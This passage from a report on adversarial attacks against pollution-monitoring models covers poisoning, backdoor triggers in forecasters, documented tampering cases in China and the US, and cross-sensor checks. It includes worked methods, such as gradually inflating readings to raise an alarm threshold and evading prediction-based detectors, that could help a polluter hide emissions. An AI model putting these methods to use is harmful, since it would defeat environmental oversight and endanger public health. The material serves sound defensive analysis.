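The paper nevertheless describes smoke detections as easy to overturn, citing rates of about 50% for YOLOv8n and 34% for RT-DETR-l. By the paper's definitions, these rates measure the opposite change, in which a model that had missed the smoke reported some after the team added the cloud. The rates also seem to be wrong. The formula averages over all 1,661 images, but YOLOv8n had missed the smoke in only 165 of them, so its rate could not exceed 10%. RT-DETR-l's rate equals the share of images in which it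 had missed the smoke, which would mean that every cloud, in every position, made it report smoke.

YOLOv8n drew a box that closely matched the added cloud 32 times, and RT-DETR-l did so 98 times, out of more than a million attempts each. Most of these errors occurred near the horizon, where the real smoke usually was. In a few cases the cloud may have covered the smoke. Every test image contained smoke, so the results do not show how often a passing cloud would cause a false alarm on a day without a fire.

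Ide and Yang suggest four ways to make the training images more varied: adding noise, inserting false clouds, combining several images into a collage, and cutting images into quarters so that the smoke appears larger and in different places. The first two resemble adversarial training, except that the changes are not optimised to deceive the model. Ide and Yang claim in their abstract that these techniques improve precision and robustness, but they did not retrain either model with them and left that test to future work.

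## Corrupting the data from which monitoring models learn

Most monitoring models have to keep learning while in use. The cell in a gas sensor ages, dust collects in a particle counter, and winter air differs from summer air, so a model fitted in July may misinterpret the same sensor's readings in January. Operators therefore retrain detectors on recent data and recalibrate sensors against official monitors. If some of the new readings are false, the updated model learns to treat them as normal, and an attacker may not need to alter any data on the day of the pollution.

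Operators can rarely avoid retraining a detector, because the system it monitors changes. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, cite two datasets recorded at different times on the same water-treatment testbed. The plant had changed so much in between that a detector trained on the older data was useless on the newer data.

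### How slow changes raise an alarm threshold

Suppose a detector raises an alarm when a day's PM2.5 reading exceeds

threshold = μ + 3σ

where μ is the mean of the last 30 daily readings and σ is their standard deviation. The true readings alternate between 16 and 24 µg/m³, so μ is 20, σ is 4 and the threshold is 32. An attacker adds 5 µg/m³ to every reading for ten days, then 10 for the next ten days and 15 for ten more.

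| Days since the start | Highest reading in the last ten days | μ | σ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 20.0 | 4.0 | 32.0 |
| 10 | 29 | 21.7 | 4.6 | 35.6 |
| 20 | 34 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 42.1 |
| 30 | 39 | 30.0 | 5.7 | 47.1 |

A reading of 39 µg/m³ would have set off the alarm on the first day, but it doesn't after 20 days of smaller increases. On day 31 the attacker stops, and the sensor correctly reports a real spike of 45 µg/m³. The spike is far above the original threshold but below the new one, so the system misses it.

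After the false readings end, the threshold rises further for a while, because a mixture of high false readings and lower true ones has a larger standard deviation. It reaches 50.6 after ten days of correct data, and a spike of 45 could pass without an alarm for more than three weeks after the attacker stops.

Poisoning suits an attacker who can change the sensor's data only before the day of the spike, or who can only push readings up. Small fires beside the sensor would raise readings without any false messages. An attacker who can still change the data on the day of the spike doesn't need poisoning and could simply report a low number.

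The method can also cause false alarms. If the attacker reports exactly 20 every day for a month, σ falls to zero and an ordinary reading of 24 sets off the alarm. A fixed limit of 35 alongside the moving threshold would have caught the spike of 45, but it would miss unusual emissions below 35, which anomaly detectors are often meant to find.

### Poisoning a detector at a water plant

Kravchik and colleagues tried gradual poisoning on an autoencoder that raises an alarm when its error stays above a threshold for a set number of time steps. The operator regularly retrains it on new data but leaves out anything that set off an alarm, so the attacker's false readings can influence the autoencoder only if they don't trigger one.

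The attacker controls one sensor and wants the detector to accept a particular false reading later, such as a low water level in a full tank, which would make the plant overfill it. The detector and the plant's controller receive the same false value. This makes the attack harder than in the concealment studies on water systems, where the attacker could send the detector a separate, harmless-looking value.

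The attacker shifts normal readings towards the planned false ones in small batches. Each retraining makes the detector tolerate a slightly larger shift. The team compared a simple version, which moves in a straight line from the normal readings to the false ones, with one that uses the model's gradient to choose each change.

They tested both the simple and gradient versions on seven manipulations of water-level sensors in SWaT, the scaled-down treatment plant. When the detector examined two time steps at once, the simple version hid all seven manipulations, using between one and 11 batches, and the gradient version hid six. When the detector examined 30 time steps, the simple version hid six but needed between five and 39 batches, and the gradient version hid four.

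The attack's success depended heavily on the alarm threshold. The team scaled each sensor's readings to a range of 1 and used a threshold of 0.2 in most tests. This favoured the attacker, since they found that a threshold of 0.05 would have caused no false alarms on the SWaT data. Hiding one slow manipulation took only one or two batches at 0.2. At 0.1, neither version could hide it unless the detector used the shortest sequences.

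Longer sequences also helped, and they only slightly reduced the average F1 score for detecting attacks, from 0.846 with single time steps to 0.828 with 30. Running a short-sequence and a long-sequence detector together appeared to help even more, though the team tried this only on artificial signals. One attack needed eight batches against the short-sequence detector, five against the long-sequence detector, and 62 against both together.

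The attacker needed full knowledge of the detector and control of the sensor while the detector was repeatedly retrained. An attacker who didn't know the retraining schedule would have to space the batches of false data further apart. In many tests on artificial signals, the false data had to outnumber the original training data several times over. During such a long attack, an operator might notice, or ordinary changes at the plant might undo the effect.

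The calculations were also too slow to run live, and the team worked only with recorded data. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) studies an attacker who alters sensor readings as they arrive, without seeing the whole dataset first, and who also tries to avoid detection. That work concerns the design of automatic controllers and assumes the attacker knows exactly how the system behaves.

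Calibration functions may also be vulnerable, since many are regressions, or formulas fitted to past measurements. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) was the first systematic study of poisoning linear regression, and used data on health care, loans and property. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) found that adding 2% false samples raised the mean squared error of a medical model by 50%. Neither result comes from air sensors, but a calibration based on a few weeks beside an official monitor may use so few measurements that a small number of false ones would matter.

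### Hidden triggers in forecasting models

In another kind of poisoning, called a backdoor attack, the attacker inserts a short pattern, the trigger, into parts of the training data and follows it each time with a false outcome. The trained model forecasts normally unless the trigger appears in live data, in which case it predicts the false outcome.

In *BACKTIME*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced such attacks for forecasts of several linked variables. They poisoned 3% of the time points in 30% of the variables, without knowing which model the victim would train. A trigger four time steps long then made the model forecast a false pattern seven steps long. On one of their five datasets, from a weather station in Jena, Germany, the average gap between the forecast and the attacker's pattern was 94.4 for models trained on clean data and 15.5 for poisoned models. But randomly generated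 triggers reduced the gap to 23.8, so most of the effect did not depend on carefully designing the trigger.

Two later studies made the attack more flexible. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes triggers that also set when the false pattern begins, with a different delay for each variable. On weather data, the gap was about 3.6, compared with 23.2 for BACKTIME in the same test. If the method worked on air quality data, a trigger in the afternoon readings could remove the evening peak from the forecast. An anomaly detector did no better than chance at finding the poisoned time points, but the team reported that check only for road traffic data.

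*BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack's reach from 12 time steps to 720, or 30 days of hourly data. It assumes a much more powerful attacker, who controls the outside company that trains the victim's model. Across six models, the average gap on weather data fell from 0.80 to 0.24 in standardised units. The ordinary forecasting error stayed at about 0.26, so a buyer who checked only the model's accuracy would find nothing wrong.

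The buyer could weaken the trigger by training the model further on clean data, but would need a lot of data. On the weather data, further training with 5% of the original training set removed about a fifth of the trigger's effect, 20% removed about two thirds, and 50% removed nearly all of it. An agency with that much clean data and computing power could have done much of the training itself.

None of these three studies used air quality data, and the closest any came to pollution was weather. To use a hidden trigger, an attacker must also alter both the training data and the live readings. The owner of a monitoring station could do both if the station's data went into a public archive. But the owner would also have to put the false outcomes into the archive, where they might contradict measurements from neighbouring stations.

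### Finding and repairing altered data

An operator could try to clean new data before a model uses it. Ilbert, Hoang and colleagues (2023) tested such a defence in *Breaking Boundaries*, using forecasts of call volume at 100 mobile-phone base stations in Milan. They call the attack poisoning, but they altered the inputs of an already trained forecaster, so in this report's terms it is an evasion attack.

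The forecaster predicted each hour's calls from three earlier values, and PGD changed one, two or all three of them by up to 30% of the data's range. In the defence, a classifier flags inputs that appear altered, and a denoiser trained to turn altered inputs back into the originals repairs them. The ordinary forecaster then makes its prediction. The table compares the defended system's mean squared error with that of an undefended forecaster and one trained only on altered data.

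| Test data | No defence | Classifier and denoiser | Trained on altered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clean | 0.0173 | 0.0188 | 0.0509 |
| Half altered, one value in each input | 0.0272 | 0.0312 | 0.0520 |
| Half altered, all three values | 0.0662 | 0.0507 | 0.0544 |
| All altered, all three values | 0.1145 | 0.0760 | 0.0579 |

The two-part defence reduced performance only slightly on clean data and helped against the larger attacks. But when the attacker changed only one value in each input, performance was worse than with no defence. As in the clean-room tests, the attacker did not try to evade the classifier.

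Ilbert and colleagues suggest that the denoiser could also keep a training archive clean, but their experiments did not include retraining. The classifier wrongly flagged 39% of clean inputs. At that rate, the denoiser would rewrite more than a third of the genuine data in a pollution archive before every update, possibly including real peaks.

### Learning from records that were already false

Training data can be false even when nobody has tried to attack a model. A plant operator may fabricate emission records to deceive an inspector, years before anyone thinks of using those records for machine learning. If an agency later trains a detector on them in good faith, the result can still resemble a successful poisoning attack.

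Suppose the limit is 35 milligrams per cubic metre and a plant emits about 80 but reports between 28 and 30 every hour. A detector trained on this history learns that a narrow band just below the limit is normal, so further fabricated readings raise no alarm. If someone repairs the instrument and it correctly reports 80, the detector raises an alarm, and the operator may conclude that the repair went wrong. An agency that retrains only on data without alarms, as in the water-plant study, would exclude the correct readings and keep the false ones.

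False records can also spread through calibration. If an official station reads 20% too low, cheap sensors calibrated beside it will too. When the true concentration is 50 µg/m³, the station and all those sensors report 40. An investigator who compared them would find excellent agreement, but the sensors no longer provide an independent check. A forecasting model trained on the falsified measurements would have wrong target values, the kind of error that did the most damage in the river study.

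Researchers have studied this experimentally in water-plant security. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* tested what happens when readings from attacks on SWaT end up in the training data as normal, which could happen by accident if labels were missing or someone merged files carelessly. The researchers added false examples amounting to 1% to 10% of the normal data. The table shows results for six of the 11 detectors.

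| Detector | F1 with clean training data | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 0.000 |

Adding false examples equal to 1% of the training data reduced the nearest-neighbour detector's score from 0.848 to 0.335. This detector judges a reading by its distance from the most similar readings in the training data, so a few false examples can make a whole type of attack look normal. Principal component analysis summarises the overall pattern of the data, which a few false examples barely change. An agency that doubts the reliability of its archived data might therefore do better with a detector that is less affected by false examples, even if it scores slightly lower on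 clean data.

The test probably exaggerates the danger for some detectors. The researchers split the data at random for most of them, so a false training example could be nearly identical to a test reading. But the test was also too easy for the detectors in one way, because the researchers set every alarm threshold using correctly labelled data. A plant that has falsified its records for years may have no correct data, and far more than 10% of its archive could be false.

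Removing outliers would not help with such an archive, because most of the values are fabricated and the few genuine readings look like errors. The agency would need measurements that the plant did not control, such as samples taken during unannounced inspections.

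## Manipulation found in real monitoring networks

In the documented cases, people manipulated pollution data by changing numbers before passing them on, blocking or washing the air that reached an instrument, or polluting when nobody was measuring. None of these methods involved computing perturbations. Most of the evidence comes from China and the United States.

### Chinese readings before and after automation

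In the 2000s, Chinese cities reported their own air pollution readings to the central government, which used them to grade city officials. The grade depended partly on "blue-sky days", when the air pollution index stayed within 100. For PM10, which includes coarser dust as well as fine particles, that meant at most 150 µg/m³. From 2006 to 2010, air quality earned a city up to 20 points:

points = 20 × (p − 0.30) / 0.55

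Here p is the share of blue-sky days in the year. A city below 30% got no points, and a city above 85% got all 20. Between those limits, each extra blue-sky day was worth about 0.1 points. Lowering a reading from 152 to 149 earned that reward, but lowering one from 140 to 120 earned nothing.

Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, looked for signs of such changes in daily data from 113 cities between 2001 and 2010. Without manipulation, readings just above a cut-off should be about as common as readings just below it. Suppose a city has 20 days a little below 150 and 20 days a little above it. If officials lower the readings on half of the days above the cut-off by a few micrograms, the data show 30 days below and 10 above. About half the cities had a sudden break of this kind for PM10. None had one for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which rarely decided whether a day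 counted as blue.

Suspicious readings were more common on days with good visibility and little wind, when a false low value is harder to notice. Ghanem and Zhang call their evidence suggestive. A city that closed factories to stay under the limit would also have many days below it, but this wouldn't create a sharp break at the cut-off because nobody can control pollution that precisely. The test would miss a city that reduced every reading by 20%, because the whole distribution would shift smoothly.

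Automated reporting later exposed that kind of falsification. Between 2012 and 2014, stations began sending their readings to the central government in real time, so local officials could no longer leave out polluted hours or report lower numbers. The instruments and methods for measuring PM10 stayed the same, so if the earlier data had been accurate, reported PM10 levels should not have shifted abruptly on the day a city switched.

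Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and after each city automated its monitoring. Reported PM10 jumped by 35 µg/m³ to an average of 99.5, so the cities had been reporting only about two thirds of the true level. Satellite data showed no such jump. These data are an imprecise check because they were monthly and covered the whole depth of the atmosphere, but real pollution is unlikely to have risen sharply in each city on its own switching date.

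The team could estimate the jump separately for 74 cities and found statistically significant under-reporting in 33. In 12 cities, the jump exceeded 75 µg/m³. Under-reporting tended to be worse in poorer and more polluted cities. Some of the average increase may reflect stricter rules on missing data, since a valid annual average now required 324 days of readings instead of 60. But leaving out polluted days was one way officials could make a city look cleaner.

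Greenstone and colleagues also used a neural network to estimate what the stations should have reported before automation. They trained it on readings from after automation, along with satellite and weather data. This approach could help agencies that want to train models on old records, but it requires trustworthy measurements from a later period.

### Cotton and water at the air inlet

Even when a station reports automatically, someone can lower its reading by changing the air that enters it. In October 2016, Chinese authorities arrested five environmental officials in Xi'an for stuffing cotton yarn into the pipes of air monitors, according to Caixin Global (2017). Cotton traps particles, so the monitors correctly measured air that was cleaner than the air outside. Officials in Xi'an also removed surveillance tapes, TRT World reported.

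Officials in two other cities, Xinyu in Jiangxi province and Xinyang in Henan, had water sprayed on monitors to try to lower the readings. The local governments said they had dismissed the officials or given them administrative punishments. The environment ministry announced this after the Xi'an arrests and before March 2018. It said that spraying disrupted monitoring even if nobody admitted intent and the readings did not clearly change. The announcement is therefore evidence of tampering, but it does not establish how inaccurate the data were.

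The tampering in all three cities happened after the automated network was complete. Automation may have led people to tamper at the monitors' inlets instead of altering records, though journalists may also have paid less attention to earlier tampering. Regulators told Greenstone and colleagues that officials typically manipulated data through selective or false reporting. The team suggests that spraying was less common, so the best-known cases are probably not the most typical.

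China responded by making tampering a crime in December 2016. Its environment ministry also brought all 1,436 of its national stations under central control and denied local authorities access to the equipment. Denying access should stop an official from opening a monitor and putting cotton inside, but it cannot prevent someone in the street from spraying water near an inlet.

### Fabricated results and the rules of 2026

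Central control of public stations does not cover the measurements that companies make or buy. In 2017, Caixin Global described a new cottage industry of consultants who specialised in falsifying emissions data. In September 2026, environment minister Huang Runqiu said fraud by monitoring agencies was still serious, according to Xinhua's *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026).

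Between the start of 2026 and late November, authorities opened cases against more than 1,400 private and public agencies that test vehicle emissions, according to China Daily's *Advanced tech enabling eco enforcement* (2026). More than 50 agencies lost their qualifications, and authorities transferred over 20 cases for criminal investigation.

China introduced two sets of national rules in 2026. The Regulations on Environmental Monitoring, in force since 1 January, cover government monitoring and the monitoring that companies must do themselves. They penalize data falsification and unlawful interference, according to Climate Cooperation China's *China establishes a national environmental monitoring system*. The Ecological and Environmental Code followed on 15 August. According to Xinhua, it bans interfering with sampling, swapping samples, changing measurement conditions, conducting sham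 monitoring, and altering or inventing records.

Putting cotton in a pipe would count as interfering with sampling, and putting water around an inlet would count as altering the monitoring conditions. The same wording could presumably cover heating a gas cell with a laser. A false reading sent to a server would be a fabricated record, whether a person or an algorithm produced it.

The campaign announced in September has three stages: finding problems across the sector, correcting them, and setting standards for future work. Agencies have to inspect themselves and report the problems they find. Fraudulent agencies have a reason to underreport, so authorities plan spot checks for concealed problems and for corrections that exist only on paper.

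### AI models that look for falsified data

The ministry also uses AI to find falsification, and vehicle testing is its main example. It has connected data from more than 17,000 inspection agencies and 6.3 million heavy vehicles, and uses models to search the data for signs of cheating devices or interference with tests.

Two accounts of the same November 2026 announcement differ on the result. China Daily reported that the models screen for 20 types of violation and that about 70% of their leads proved accurate. VietnamPlus reported that more than 20 models had helped to detect over 70% of the fraud cases the ministry identified. The China Daily figure could be true even if the models missed most of the fraud. For example, if 1,000 agencies commit fraud and the models flag 100 agencies, 70 of them correctly, then 70% of the leads are accurate but the models have found only 7% of the fraudulent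 agencies. Even the VietnamPlus figure leaves out fraud that nobody discovered.

These are official claims, and the ministry does not appear to have published a method for either. It also said the proportion of fraudulent inspection agencies had fallen by 48 percentage points since 2024, which is hard to believe because it would mean that at least 48% were fraudulent then. The ministry may have meant a fall of 48%, such as from 10% to about 5%.

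The ministry monitors rivers using satellite images and models that search social media every day for complaints about water pollution. It sent nearly 2,800 leads to local authorities in 2026. Public posts can reveal pollution that no instrument measures, but anyone can post a misleading photograph, so a competitor can easily cause a false alarm.

AI screening is replacing some visits to factories. On-site checks fell by nearly 40% in 2025, while the share that found problems rose by 10 to 25 percentage points, according to Caixin Global's *China Uses Satellites and AI to Ramp Up Pollution Crackdown* (2026). These are also ministry figures without a published method, and they do not by themselves show that inspectors found more violations. For example, if 20% of 1,000 visits had found problems before, the total would have been 200, compared with 180 to 270 from 600 visits at a rate of 30%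 to 45%.

Mistakes by the models also do more harm when there are fewer routine visits. An inspector on a random visit may discover a bypass pipe that carries gas around the instrument. If models choose nearly all the sites, a factory whose data look normal may go years without an inspection.

Chimneys are a difficult case because the plant usually operates the equipment that reports its emissions. In *Machine learning classifiers to detect data pattern change of continuous emission monitoring*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2025) used classifiers to look for changes in the pattern of the data, which can be a sign of fabrication. Their example was a chemical industrial park.

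Suppose a plant's hourly emissions average 30 milligrams per cubic metre with a standard deviation of 6, and the limit is 35. If the readings follow a bell curve, about 20% of them will exceed the limit. If the standard deviation then falls to 1 while the average stays the same, almost none will. A classifier could identify the week when the pattern changed, but an inspector would still have to find out whether the cause was tampering or something legitimate, such as a new filter or a steadier fuel supply. If the operator had fabricated the data from the beginning, there might be no change to detect.

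### Polluting when nobody is measuring

Polluters can also change when they pollute instead of tampering with the monitor. In the United States, many particle monitors used to run only every third or sixth day because a technician had to collect each filter. The EPA published the schedule online. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used this schedule as a natural experiment and measured pollution on days when the monitors were off, using satellite data from 2001 to 2013.

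Around sites that measured every sixth day, the satellite detected 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days than on other days. The gap rose to more than 7% when a county's recent pollution was close to the legal limit and nearly disappeared when its air had been clean. It also disappeared after a monitor closed, and sites that measured daily showed no gap. The result is convincing because of these comparisons and because a six-day cycle matches neither the working week nor any obvious weather pattern.

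The satellite passed over at about 10:30 in the morning and measured the whole column of air, so the percentages are not direct estimates of what people breathed. They also do not identify who changed their behaviour. Zou found larger gaps in areas with many wood product manufacturers, which often have spare capacity and can shift production between days. Local governments may have helped coordinate the reductions. In 346 cities and metropolitan areas, officials were 10% more likely to issue air quality warnings, which ask people to pollute less, on days when monitors were running.

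A newer analysis by the EPA Office of Inspector General found larger gaps but is harder to interpret. *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) reports that fine-particle pollution between 2014 and 2020 was about 9% (0.60 µg/m³) higher on days when monitors on a three-day schedule were off. Those monitors are off two days in three, so the true annual average would be about 0.40 µg/m³ higher than the measured one. A site that reported 8.7 µg/m³ would then be above the annual limit of 9 µg/m³.

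The office also found a gap of about 4% at daily sites, where Zou had found none. Its result for sites on the six-day schedule was inconclusive, although Zou had found a gap there. The two studies cover different years and use different data. The inspector general used pollution maps that combined satellite data with readings from monitoring sites, so the comparison was not fully independent of the monitors. Daily monitors also go offline unexpectedly, and a fire or heat wave could both raise pollution and interrupt the measurements.

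When the office examined sites individually, 151 of 423 on an intermittent schedule had significantly worse air when they were off, compared with 22 of 609 daily sites. If the office used the usual 5% significance level, chance alone would produce about 15 such daily sites, so that result is weak. The result for intermittent sites is much stronger, although some sites had cleaner air when they were off.

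The inspector general found no evidence of malicious behaviour at any particular site. EPA's air office said its own analyses did not support the inspector general's findings, but it did not share those analyses. It still agreed to stop publishing the schedule and to build a screening tool for fine-particle data by the end of January 2026. People can review only a small share of the data. In one 2024 audit in the San Francisco Bay Area, EPA examined about 20 data points in detail. Such an audit covers three years, during which the local agency would have submitted an estimated 446,004 data points for fine particles alone.

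A Texas case shows how a company might respond to a continuous monitor. Oxbow Calcining processes an oil-refining by-product in Port Arthur and emits large amounts of sulphur dioxide. It obtained readings from a nearby state monitor every five minutes and combined them with wind data. Sadasivam and Aldern report in *Any Way the Wind Blows* that software emailed employees when the wind blew towards the monitor and the readings passed a set level.

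The journalists analysed a year of operating data, from June 2018 to June 2019, that had become public through a lawsuit. Oxbow shut down at least one of a group of kilns about 40% of the time when the wind blew north, towards the monitor, but did not make such changes when the wind blew in other directions. The journalists concluded that Oxbow had probably broken the law by adjusting its operations to the wind.

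Oxbow called the analysis flawed. It said earlier changes to its operations, which it acknowledged in court, were experiments to bring the plant into compliance. A former business partner accused the company in court of timing production to avoid the monitor. Strott (2026) recounts in *A prodigious Port Arthur polluter will voluntarily install pollution controls* that Oxbow called this "a conspiracy theory" and won the case. The company plans to fit pollution controls to two of its four kilns by April 2027.

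The inspector general describes what appears to be the same dispute without naming the company, and says that Oklahoma's regulator withdrew the firm's access to five-minute data there after someone alleged that the firm was using the readings to avoid exceeding the limit. Public data help residents and researchers, but delaying them by a day would make them much less useful for this kind of adjustment.

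### Flares that satellites cannot see

Oil and gas companies burn unwanted gas in flares, which satellites detect by their heat. The system behind the World Bank's global estimates uses infrared instruments on three satellites. The smallest flare it can reliably detect burns about 8,000 cubic metres of gas a day, according to the World Bank's *Updating the Global Gas Flaring Tracker and Data Methodology* (2026). A flare can also escape detection if its flame is inside a metal enclosure.

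*Global gas flaring volumes may be underestimated* (Seymour, Xie and Kang, 2025) compares satellite estimates of flaring in Western Canada with the volumes that companies reported from 2012 to 2023. The satellites missed about 57% of the reported volume. Most of the missed flares were too small for the satellites to detect. Enclosed flames accounted for about 17% of the reported volume, a little under a third of what the satellites missed.

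The companies had reported these flares to the regulator, although the satellite could not detect them. The comparison provides no evidence that anyone enclosed a flame to avoid detection, but it shows that enclosing a flame can hide it without interfering with the satellite, its data or the software that analyses them.

Enclosed flares have become a political issue in Colorado, which banned routine flaring in 2020 but still allows flaring for safety and in some other circumstances. Official figures, based on company reports, show that flaring and venting fell from 2,589 million cubic feet in 2021 to 671 million in 2023. Campaigners told Gas Outlook that enclosed flares make the remaining flaring look rarer than it is. One flare that was supposed to burn 98% of its gas burned only 69.6% in a 2020 test, so it released about 15 times as much unburned gas as intended. An enclosure hides the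 heat from a flare detector, but a methane satellite might still detect the escaping gas if the leak were large enough.

### How these cases compare with the laboratory attacks

The people in these cases needed access to an inlet, authority over the records or control over when a plant emitted, but not a model's parameters. They could also make large changes. Greenstone and colleagues found that Chinese cities had been hiding about a third of their PM10, far more than a perturbation designed to look normal could usually hide. Before automation, nobody in the central government checked each reading, so the cities had little reason to compute their changes carefully.

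The timing of the suspected manipulation resembles some of the laboratory work. Ghanem and Zhang found suspicious readings close to a cut-off and on days when a false value was hard to notice. An efficient attacker of the 24-reading forecaster would likewise change the data only when the forecast was near the alarm level. If the accusation against Oxbow is correct, its method was similar to a black-box attack. Employees could change how the plant operated, see how the monitor responded and adjust again. Readings took up to 30 minutes to arrive, but the company had only a few things to adjust, so it did not need thousands of attempts.

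A larger difference is that many of the instruments worked correctly. The Xi'an monitors accurately measured filtered air, and the American ones accurately measured the air on the days they ran. A model that resisted every small perturbation would still have accepted those readings, because nobody had perturbed the data.

None of these cases involved a computed attack on an environmental AI model. The closest parallel is Volkswagen, which Zou mentions as an example of strategic behaviour. Its cars had software that detected an official emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted. The software changed the real emissions, not the tester's data.

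No known case involves a computed attack, but this is only weak evidence that none has happened. Investigators can find cotton in a pipe or compare a city's reports with satellite data, whereas a small change to a model's input might look like ordinary sensor noise. Until recently, there was also little reason to attempt such an attack, since few agencies used AI to decide which factories to inspect. The incentive is growing in China, where a company that fools the screening model may now avoid an inspection.

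## Checking readings against other sensors and physical laws

A factory can feed filtered air to its own sensor, but it usually can't filter the air around a sensor at the school next door. If the two sensors' readings normally rise and fall together, a low reading at the factory during a smog episode will look wrong, even if it has a valid digital signature. This kind of check can expose a false reading regardless of how someone produced it. Its effectiveness depends on how many other measurements constrain the reading and how many of those the attacker also controls.

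### Five sensors on one street

Suppose five sensors measure the same air and correctly read 38, 39, 40, 41 and 42 µg/m³ of PM2.5. An attacker then makes some of them report 10.

| False sensors | Readings | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38, 39, 40, 41, 42 | 40 | 40 |
| One | 10, 38, 39, 41, 42 | 34 | 39 |
| Two | 10, 10, 39, 41, 42 | 28.4 | 39 |
| Three | 10, 10, 10, 39, 41 | 22 | 10 |

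If an alarm sounds at 35 and the system uses the mean, one false sensor is enough to silence it. The median still works with two false sensors, because it stays within the range of the three genuine readings whatever those two report. With three false sensors, the median becomes exactly what the attacker chose and is further from the true value than the mean.

The median also treats all sensors as interchangeable. On a real street, the sensor beside the bus stop might always read higher than the one in the courtyard, so a better check would learn what each sensor normally reads given the other sensors' readings.

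### Predicting each sensor from the others

Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2018), in *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, developed such a check and then attacked it. For each sensor s they trained a model fₛ that predicts its reading from the other sensors. An alarm sounds if

|yₛ − fₛ(y₋ₛ)| > τₛ

where yₛ is the reading, y₋ₛ stands for the readings of all the other sensors, and τₛ is the threshold for that sensor. The attacker knows every model and threshold, can alter up to B sensors, and wants one of them, c, to report as low a value as possible. The attacker therefore has to

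minimise ỹc

subject to |ỹₛ − fₛ(ỹ₋ₛ)| ≤ τₛ for every detector s, with at most B altered readings

where ỹ stands for the readings after the attack. The condition applies to honest sensors too. Lowering one reading changes the predictions for its neighbours, so a sensor that nobody touched may set off its own alarm.

Suppose all five sensors on the street should read 40. The system predicts each reading as the average of the other four and flags any reading that differs from its prediction by more than 10. An attacker who controls one sensor can lower its reading to 30 without being flagged. Controlling a second sensor lets the attacker lower the first to 26.7, because the second sensor's reading is part of the average used to predict the first. With a third, the attacker can reach 24. A fourth doesn't help, because lowering the first reading any further would leave the one uncompromised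 sensor more than 10 above its own prediction.

The check limits the size of the false reading but doesn't prevent it. Halving the thresholds would halve all these changes, but it would also cause more false alarms. Ghafouri and colleagues treated the choice of thresholds as a game in which the defender sets them first and the attacker responds with the most damaging attack that triggers no alarm. Their method finds the sensor where that attack does the most damage and lowers its threshold slightly. It then raises the threshold where an attack does the least damage, to keep the total number of false alarms about the same. It recalculates the attack and repeats these steps until the result stops improving.

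They tested the method on a simulated chemical plant with five safety-critical sensors. Each detector used 36 other sensors and nine control signals. The new thresholds clearly reduced the damage from the worst undetected attack without increasing the total number of false alarms, but they showed this only for linear models. Neural networks predicted the readings more accurately but tended to be easier to deceive, often by a wide margin. Averaging a neural network with a linear model did not solve this problem.

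The attacker in this test was as strong as possible, which makes the improvement credible. The false alarm rate was less realistic, because the researchers aimed for an average of one hour between false alarms, and few environmental agencies could investigate about 24 a day. The temperatures, pressures and flows in a chemical plant also depend on each other much more closely than the readings of two air sensors linked by wind. Predictions of outdoor pollution would probably be less accurate, so the thresholds would have to be wider, which would let an attacker change readings more without raising an alarm.

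### When the true concentrations can still be recovered

An operator may want to know the true pollution level as well as whether someone is attacking the network. A 2018 simulation in *The Internet of Things* placed 500 air sensors at random in a city two kilometres square, divided into nine sectors. Each sensor measured only its own sector, with a typical random error of about 3 µg/m³, but kept an estimate for all nine. It exchanged estimates with sensors up to 200 metres away and updated its own by

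new estimate = old estimate − β × (total difference from neighbours' estimates) + α × (average measurement − old estimate for own sector)

The second term spreads information across the city, and the third keeps each estimate close to the sensor's own measurement. The constants α and β set the strength of each correction. A sensor reports an attack if its estimate differs too much from any neighbour's. The permitted difference shrinks over time because estimates from uncompromised sensors move closer together, so an attacker who wants to avoid an alarm has to make the false values less and less misleading.

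| Compromised sensors | Result |
|---|---|
| None | All sensors recovered the nine concentrations, with no alarm |
| Half of those in the centre sector | Disruptive attacks eventually caused an alarm; hidden ones only slowed the recovery |
| All of those in the centre sector | The other sensors could not recover the concentrations and noticed nothing |

If the sectors are equal in size, the centre holds about 56 of the 500 sensors, or 11% of the network. If no other sensors measure the centre, an attacker who controls these can defeat the method even when the rest of the network reports correctly.

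The paper also gives two general conditions. To detect an attack on s sensors, the network must still be able to determine every concentration after losing any s of them. To identify the false ones, it must still be able to do this after losing any 2s sensors. With five sensors measuring the same air, the network can therefore detect up to four false ones but identify no more than two, which was also the median's limit. With two sensors, it can detect a disagreement but not tell which one is wrong. Message authentication helps meet these conditions by making it harder for one attacker to impersonate many sensors.

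The simulation kept pollution constant through 20,000 rounds of messages. At one round per second, those rounds would take five and a half hours, during which a real plume could appear and blow away. The simulation also gave each sector a single concentration, so it could not represent a leak that reached only one sensor.

### Finding the sensor that changed

Replayed readings from an earlier day look normal on their own but may contradict current readings from other sensors, as in the water-system tests.

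Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2021), in *Feature Shift Detection*, developed a test for this mismatch. It fits one statistical model, p, to readings from a clean period and another, q, to recent readings. For each sensor j, it then calculates

γⱼ = average of ( ∂log p(x)/∂xⱼ − ∂log q(x)/∂xⱼ )²

where x is a full set of readings and xⱼ is the one from sensor j. If the models use bell curves, each derivative reflects how far the reading is from what the other sensors predict, adjusted for the normal prediction error. A large γⱼ means that the sensor's relationship with the others has changed. To find out how large γⱼ can become by chance, the test mixes the old and recent readings, draws new samples from the mixture and repeats the calculation. If any sensor exceeds that level, the test reports an attack and names the sensor with the largest γⱼ.

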